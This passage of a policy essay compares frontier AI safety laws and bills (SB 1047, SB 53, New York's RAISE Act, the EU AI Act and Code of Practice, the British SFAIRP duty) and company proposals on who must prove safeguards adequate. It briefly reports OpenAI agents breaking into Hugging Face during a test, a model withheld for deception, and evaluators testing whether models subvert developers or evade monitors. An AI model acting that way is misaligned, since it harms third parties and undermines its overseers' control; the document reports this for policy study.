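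ARI also tries to limit capture. It would eventually let accredited private examiners do some of the examinations, but developers would pay them through a fund controlled by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The government would still do some examinations itself, and passing an examination would never make a developer immune from lawsuits.

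A legislature could also combine the two approaches, depending on the danger. Every frontier developer could owe the SFAIRP duty, enforced by inspections and prosecutions. Only a developer whose model was approaching a listed ability, such as designing biological weapons, would need permission to continue. The regulator could then focus its limited expertise on a few decisions, and most releases would go ahead without waiting for approval.

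A law requiring permission first would need a deadline for the regulator and a rule for what happens when it misses one. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a developer could get permission by submitting more evidence than the regulator had time to read. If it counted as refusal, an underfunded regulator could stop AI development without deciding that a model was dangerous. A compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline once, for published reasons, and give the developer a quick appeal in which it still had to show that its safeguards were adequate.

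## How close have AI laws and bills come to such a duty?

None of the main American or European laws on frontier AI both requires developers to do everything reasonably practicable and makes them prove they did. California's bill SB 1047 came close to parts of that combination. The legislature weakened the bill's standard over seven months, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it in September 2024.

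### SB 1047 starts with ruling out the danger

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* on 7 February 2024. As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and others that performed similarly. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes people might make to the model after training.

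A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including those involving mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

The developer certified its conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but no official had to agree with it. A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train its model, but it had to protect the model from theft, follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the model would lack hazardous capabilities or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. If an "unreasonable risk" remained despite these measures, the developer could not start training.

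Doubt therefore counted against the developer, but at first it led only to more precautions. In the terms Clymer and colleagues later used for safety cases, a developer that could not argue inability (that its model was incapable of causing a catastrophe) had to argue control (that its precautions would prevent one).

Industry groups objected to the first step. In a coalition letter that March, CalChamber (2024) complained that nobody could tell how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or what safety margin was reasonable. The complaint had some merit, because the developer had to make its determination before the model existed. The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", but a frontier developer could seldom use it.

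### From excluding a possibility to giving assurance

The April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed "shall" to "may", so a developer no longer had to make the determination. If the developer made one anyway and the model passed, the model received a "limited duty exemption" from the other requirements. A developer that claimed the exemption mistakenly but in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met those requirements.

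Under the April text, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it before the release. The text did not require the other developer to have told anyone, so read literally, it could have held a company responsible for missing a danger described only in a competitor's private test results.

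R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the exemption would codify the precautionary principle and make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". This was an exaggeration, since a developer without the exemption could still proceed with safeguards in place. In a later draft, the California Legislature also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and by June the bill specified that reasonable assurance meant neither full nor practical certainty.

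*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed removing the exemption. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol. From 2028, it would also need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing the model.

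At this stage, the bill came closest to a permissioning regime. A developer would have had to wait until it satisfied an auditor, just as an offshore operator must wait until its safety case is accepted. The committee insisted that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". Private auditors would indeed have made the decisions, but they would have needed the state's approval to act as auditors.

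### The letters that pressed for "reasonable care"

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July text, California could sue a company for large penalties because its testing did not provide reasonable assurance, even if its model had caused no harm. Anthropic thought this approach might suit a mature industry, but it argued that the best safety practices in AI were still "the subject of original scientific research", so the state might well require the wrong ones. It had spent months writing its own safety framework, yet found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product.

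Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic saw an advantage in letting sceptics "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own risk.

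That is also the plan's main weakness, because the risk would fall on other people too, and liability deters a company less when the damage could exceed its assets. The British duty, by contrast, applies before any harm occurs, even to new technology. Still, Anthropic accepted that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them, and that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to do so.

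Wiener's amendments of 15 August adopted part of this. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The overview defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and calls it the most common standard in tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm.

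"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" require different evidence. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend and the results are ambiguous. It cannot give reasonable assurance that the model is safe, but it may still have taken reasonable care, because it did what a careful company would do. To give reasonable assurance, the developer would have had to resolve the uncertainty or add safeguards until it no longer mattered. It is less certain that reasonable care would require this, so that standard leaves more of the danger with the public.

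### What the legislature passed

The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August set two limits for developers. They had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to put appropriate safeguards in place. They also could not release a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. Because the second limit did not mention care, a developer that had done everything a careful company would do might still have had to withhold a model that remained too dangerous, which SFAIRP alone might not require.

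A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

Anthropic had wanted courts to examine the developer's care only after a catastrophe. The final bill would have required care from the beginning, and California's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt. Civil penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing,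 the first penalty could have reached $20 million. The state could also have sought damages.

The bill did not move the burden of proof on reasonable care to the developer. The Attorney General, as the plaintiff, would ordinarily have had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the developer had been careless or that the risk was unreasonable. The legislature did include a presumption elsewhere in the bill. It presumed that a developer had properly told employees about their whistleblowing rights if it displayed a notice or sent them one every year.

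The bill would still have made developers supply much of the evidence. They would have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep the records until five years after they withdrew the model. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full audit report. The bill no longer required the auditor to certify a model before its release. These duties would have addressed part of the courts' reason in Davies for reversing the burden, because the state would not have had to rely on the developer's goodwill to find out what precautions it had taken.

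### The veto

The changes did not satisfy most of the industry. SIIA and CTA (2024), two trade associations, asked Newsom for a veto on 30 August, arguing that the bill would force developers "to anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". They also objected to "placing the onus" on well-intentioned developers instead of on the people who misuse models. The first complaint fits the original bill better than the final one, because reasonable care does not require developers to anticipate every misuse. On the second, the bill would have given developers a duty, but the state would have had to prove that they had broken it.

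OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on other grounds and did not dispute the standard of care. In its letter of 21 August, it argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that companies might leave California. Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) also lists Google and Meta among the opponents and Elon Musk among the cautious supporters.

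Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that misleading accounts of the bill's text caused some of the dispute and influenced the final amendments.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. Because his objections had little to do with the standard of care or proof, the veto is weak evidence that a duty of reasonable care is politically impossible. It is no evidence about a reverse burden, which the bill did not contain.

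### The American laws now on the books

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mentions care only in its introductory findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding can help a court interpret a law, but it does not create a duty that the state can enforce.

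The enforceable duties concern transparency. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, decides when a model is too dangerous and chooses safeguards, but the developer can choose its own approach to each. The developer must also report serious incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

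To win, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove that the company broke its own framework or another of these rules, but not that anyone was in danger. Proving a breach is much easier than proving carelessness if the framework contains a precise promise, such as testing a model for biological-weapons skills before release, but much harder if the company has promised only to use "appropriate" safeguards. The law does not punish a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, though a company relying on this exception might have to prove that it applied.

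New York's legislature went further at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it passed in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban closely resembled the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with wording similar to California's. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

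Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, which begin in 2028. Auditors can look inside a company before anything has gone wrong, so the state need not rely only on what the company publishes. How much the audits raise the standard of safety depends on whether auditors can call a company's framework inadequate, which would make them more like HSE inspectors, or can only check that the company followed it. If they can only check that, a company with a weak framework will pass as long as it follows it.

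A federal law could override all three, but by early October 2026 Congress had not passed a general law pre-empting state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

### The duty in Article 55

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to regulating the risk itself. Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

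The Act does put a burden on the provider over whether its model is covered. It presumes that a model has the relevant high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider that claims an exception must present well-supported arguments that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can reject arguments that fail to show this. The presumption is written into the statute, unlike the cancer policy that OSHA defended in Benzene.

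Article 55 does not specify how far the provider of a covered model must reduce the risk. It sets no threshold, does not use the words "reasonably practicable", and does not define when a safeguard costs too much.

### Acceptance criteria under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of that gap for providers that sign it. Under Commitment 4, a provider sets its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and apply them with a safety margin that reflects uncertainty in its evidence.

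The provider may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion.

This amounts to a safety case, though it is not called one, and the provider should delay the model while doubts remain unresolved. But the provider chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement, and it does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept the report. In this respect the Code is closer to the British rules for chemical sites than to those for offshore platforms.

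Like other thresholds, the acceptance criteria give a provider that comfortably meets them little reason to add even cheap safeguards.

### What the Commission must show before it fines a provider

Article 101, which has applied since August 2026, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules. It must also send its preliminary findings to the provider and give the provider a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

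Fining a provider would be harder than a British prosecution in which section 40 applies, because the Commission would have to prove intention or negligence as well as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk. If the Commission's experts and the provider's were equally convincing, the fine should fail.

The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding requested information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a formal request to take safety measures, and these cases are easier to prove. It can request safety measures only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which takes less evidence than proving a breach. The provider can argue in court that the request was unlawful.

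Providers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't still owe every duty in Article 55. The Act requires them to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

This is the closest the European rules come to a reverse burden on safety measures. It works somewhat like section 17 of the 1974 Act, on departures from an approved code. But section 17 can lead directly to a conviction, whereas a provider's unconvincing explanation does not by itself establish negligence, and the Commission must still make the findings that Article 101 requires. Signing does not fully protect a provider either, since under the Code adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

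### One's own framework, or everything practicable

| Text | Safety standard | Who must prove what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or give reasonable assurance through safeguards | Developer certifies its own conclusion; state must prove a violation | Extra duties if the danger remains possible; civil penalties for violations |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | State | Injunctions, damages, and penalties of up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
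| California SB 53 | Publish and follow one's own framework | State | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish and follow one's own framework | State | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Developer must undergo the audit | Auditor's findings may reveal failures |
| AI Act, Articles 55 and 101 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Commission must show intention or negligence; a provider outside the Code must demonstrate other adequate means | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
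| Code of Practice, Commitment 4 | Keep risks acceptable under one's own justified criteria | Provider must justify its decision to the AI Office | Provider must not proceed if risks are unacceptable |
| UK 1974 Act | Everything reasonably practicable | Employer, once the prosecution has proved duty and risk | Fine, or up to two years in prison |

These standards can lead to different decisions about the same safeguard. The filter in the earlier biological-weapons example was worth £5.66 million. If it cost £12 million, about twice that, an SFAIRP duty with a disproportion factor of 3 would still require the developer to buy it, because the developer would have to spend up to £16.98 million. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court that compared costs and benefits in the ordinary way would probably let the developer leave it out.

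Under SB 53, whether the developer must install such a filter depends on its published framework. The developer can leave out a £1,000 filter that the framework does not promise, but it must install a promised one even if it costs £100 million, which is more than SFAIRP would demand with a factor of 10. A framework law can therefore be stricter than the British duty while the promise lasts. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so an expensive promise may not last long.

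This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little, because a company that promises more can be found in violation more often, and violations of a vague framework are harder to prove. Under SFAIRP, by contrast, a court decides what the company should have done, so the company can't lower the standard by rewriting its policy.

Published frameworks could still help to build a stricter duty. They show which safeguards several companies consider affordable, and a regulator could use them to establish good practice, as HSE does in other industries. SB 1047 would have included a direct test of whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of its competitors. A legislature that already has a framework law could restore this test without creating a new institution, and decide separately whether the developer or the state should bear the burden of proof.

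## How have AI companies and regulators responded?

Companies and officials have argued far more about whether to regulate frontier AI than about how much a developer must do or who must prove it. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted in outline that developers should have to show their safeguards are adequate before going further. They mostly meant meeting an agreed safety standard or satisfying a company's own reviewers, whereas Section 40 would require a developer to satisfy a court that it could not reasonably have done more.

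### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI urged Congress to pass binding safety rules for the most capable models. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the new position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that violates human intentions or established limits) and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place".

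That sentence puts a burden of some kind on developers, but it does not specify who must be convinced, how strong the evidence must be or what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. A legislature could satisfy it with a legal burden, an evidential burden or a report that nobody has to accept. The word "effective" also does not mean "everything reasonably practicable".

Lehane also wanted governments to agree on "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. A company that could not meet one without slowing down would have to slow down. This proposal went further than SFAIRP, under which a developer could argue that the cost of delay was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

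He endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. One sets up a process for recognising independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and another regulates AI auditors. Newsom signed both that day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These laws could help supply people qualified to judge a developer's evidence.

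OpenAI's leaders later described something closer to affirmative safety. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability thresholds, at each of which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before proceeding. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but they left open where the threshold would lie and how a developer would pass.

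### Who judges OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI had already begun to write a similar rule for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* pointed out that the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not internal use or release.

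卜 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that OpenAI planned:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must reply.
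3. A group of senior leaders reviews the case. It includes the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any member can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors receive enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted independent experts to write, but someone inside the company writes it. The vetoes put the burden of proof on the training team, because one unconvinced leader can stop the work. If three leaders each had a 30% chance of objecting to a doubtful run and decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. However, leaders who share commercial goals are unlikely to decide that independently.

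Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This would not necessarily have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but let the test continue. If staff see an alert but misunderstand it, a reviewer still has to be willing to stop the test.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases. It had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor.

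The blogger thezvi thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried out the September guidelines. But he doubted, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the decision did not rest with one level of management.

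On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work from within: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the plan for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under the plan, Apollo will send six people for four months to test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

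A safety case for a powerful agent would have to address much the same questions, so Apollo's findings could support or undermine it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. An assessor who can criticise a safety case has less power than an offshore regulator, which can keep a platform closed by rejecting its safety case.

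### How developers decide that they have done enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the same condition applies during development. Unlike ALARP, the word "sufficiently" leaves open how far OpenAI must reduce the risks. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends.

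Other companies follow a similar pattern, according to a report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer first tests whether a model has an ability that could enable severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Forum says the choice of safeguards depends on factors such as who might attack the system, how people will use it, technical constraints, the developer's resources and its target level of residual risk. Developers also weigh safety against usefulness. For instance, removing from the training data all biology that could help someone make a weapon would also make a model worse at helping to develop vaccines.

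Under HSE's approach, a developer could not justify weaker protection by saying it was short of money or engineers. HSE also presumes in favour of each safeguard, whereas the Forum describes a balance with no presumption on either side. A loss of usefulness could count as a sacrifice in a British-style test, but a modest loss would not excuse a developer from preventing a much larger expected harm.

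The Forum acknowledges that the benefit of a safeguard can be uncertain. A few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, and a model that has "unlearned" dangerous information may recover it with little further training. Developers test safeguards together as well as separately because two that work alone may fail in combination. Some have started to use these tests to estimate residual risk. An ALARP duty would require such estimates for each additional safeguard.

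### Pausing only with a lead

Competition can weaken a company's commitment to itself, as it did at Anthropic. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

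The reasoning behind such a change is that a pause achieves less if a rival carries on. Suppose withholding a model would prevent ten expected deaths from misuse and cost its developer £100 million. HSE values preventing a death at £2,264,000, so the benefit is £22.64 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to bear costs of up to £226.4 million, so it must withhold the model.

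Suppose that 80% of the misuse would move to a rival's equally dangerous model. Withholding the first model would then prevent only two deaths overall, and the spending limit would fall to £45.28 million, so the developer could release the model.

The 1974 Act makes employers responsible for the risks from their own businesses, which favours the first calculation. If an AI law did the same and covered both companies, the rival would have to withhold its model too, and both decisions together could prevent all ten deaths. The second calculation would be more persuasive if the rival were foreign and outside the law's reach, so a drafter would need to specify whether courts may consider that calculation.

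Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI argued in its proposal for shared thresholds that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. These are reasons for a common legal duty, but they don't determine whether it should be a threshold or a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP).

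### What the companies want from Congress

OpenAI's federal blueprint, which appeared by June 2026, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". Companies would have to adopt appropriate safeguards and would face some form of accountability if they failed to meet their obligations. It was unclear what should happen if tests suggested a model was too dangerous to release.

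If CAISI can only make recommendations, a developer can release a model while the government is still unsure whether it is safe. A prosecutor or claimant might later use a recommendation to show that a safeguard had been practicable. But the burden of proof would shift only if the law presumed that a developer who ignored a recommendation had breached its duty, as section 17 of the 1974 Act does for codes of practice.

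The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations, but its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that it doesn't state. A British-style duty would face a similar difficulty at first, because AI inspectors would have little accepted good practice to rely on.

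OpenAI later proposed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This would divide responsibility much as the 1974 Act does on a shared worksite. The proposal does not define how much security is required, and "so far as is reasonably practicable" is one standard that could be used.

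Anthropic asked for stronger powers than OpenAI's first blueprint had proposed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his proposals for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
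- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any judged unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

This is a considerable change from Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which the company objected to enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. If the evidence were inconclusive, a developer could proceed under the government's proposed power to block unsafe models, but not under the proposed thresholds. A bill that combined the two would need to specify which rule applied to each decision.

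Amodei also wrote that AI's risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Like a risk threshold, that aim differs from ALARP, because a very small risk may still be cheap to reduce.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. The body's standards could become a starting point for judging good practice.

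### Objections to the duty and objections to regulation

Companies and their critics seldom discuss ALARP or reverse burdens by name, but some of their objections would apply to both. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raised one directly about the burden of proof. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that an executive order on voluntary testing had in practice created compulsory licensing. He wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, because of security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

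These examples give some support to ARI's claim that officials were preventing releases. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to show. He expected the government to keep refusing until it had a safety standard. He accepted that the dangers were real and that the government had to act, so his objection is to imposing a burden of proof before deciding what the developer must prove. SFAIRP would only partly address that objection, because a court could apply the test but developers would have few precedents or codes to guide them.

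Some critics, by contrast, think a "reasonably practicable" standard would require too little. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complained that OpenAI treated reinforcement learning as necessary and offered only to minimise incidents. He thought the company should train this way only if it could guarantee, however hard that was, that its models would not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure.

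Heelan in effect wanted an absolute duty, like the one the European Commission thought European law required of employers. Thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage was limited and OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if the damage might be catastrophic. His position resembles ALARP combined with an upper limit, except that he would also make the company pay for the harm it failed to prevent.

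Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, said aviation's practice of investigating accidents to prevent the next one, without assigning blame or liability, was particularly relevant to AI (The Straits Times, *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*). Reverse burdens of proof, which he was not discussing, could discourage the openness that such investigations need. A legislature could reduce this conflict by separating safety investigations from prosecutions, but prosecutors would then need their own access to the evidence.

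Other criticism would apply to almost any costly safety law, whichever party bore the burden of proof. Critics close to the White House told reporters that AI companies were lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane responded that rules should cover only the few companies with the most capable systems.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities, rather than trying to make it safe enough to build. Thezvi's criticism of Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is less absolute. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubted that careful management and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, that is another reason to put a fixed limit above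 the duty.

### British regulators and ministers

HSE said in a December 2025 statement that existing law already covers AI at work, because the 1974 Act's goal-setting duties apply whatever technology an employer uses. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including those from cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP).

In a later version, HSE keeps this position and promises new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. HSE also oversees AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for use at work. HSE does not mention developers of general-purpose models in either version, and a model that an employer uses over the internet may not count as a workplace product. HSE takes no position in the statement on whether AI developers should bear a reverse burden.

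Existing law could therefore place the burden of proof on a developer's customer. Suppose a warehouse company uses a general-purpose model to direct its forklifts, and the model sends one into a worker. If prosecutors charge the company under the 1974 Act, it bears the burden under section 40. It can give evidence about barriers, speed limits and human supervision, but only the developer knows how the model was trained and tested. One of the main reasons for the burden in Davies was that the accused has ready access to the facts, which would be true here only of the company's own precautions.

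HSE says that, in general, those who create risks are best placed to control them. That is also an argument for giving the developer its own duty, though Parliament would have to decide whether to extend the Act that far.

As of September 2026, the UK government had published no plan to introduce such a duty. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill, more than two years after the election in which Labour had promised to regulate the most powerful models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee cannot make the government legislate. If ministers introduced a bill that copied section 40, its supporters would have to justify the reverse burden of proof under Article 6(2), which is the kind of question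 the committee exists to examine.

### The White House accord and the Florida motion

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

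Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It creates no legal duty that a developer could breach, so it places no burden of proof on anyone. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four outside assessors as part of meeting the accord, and the assessors' reports might still help a regulator decide later which precautions are practicable.

The day before the accord, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, publicised a motion for a much stricter measure, an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT further until third parties had approved its safeguards. The order would put OpenAI in much the same position as an offshore operator without an accepted safety case. But Florida would first have to persuade the court to intervene, and some commentators doubted that the case would survive a free-speech defence.

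The motion relied partly on OpenAI's admissions that it did not fully understand its models and that they might endanger humanity. A company's public candour can thus help its opponents in court. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies that apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

Congress may become more willing to legislate in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton reports that Democratic leaders support a bill on AI's dangers but may meet resistance from the White House. Amodei has said he opposes broad pre-emption of state AI laws, while OpenAI proposed in its June blueprint that a federal framework replace state laws on the same frontier risks. If Congress adopted OpenAI's approach, states might lose the power to impose a British-style duty on developers.
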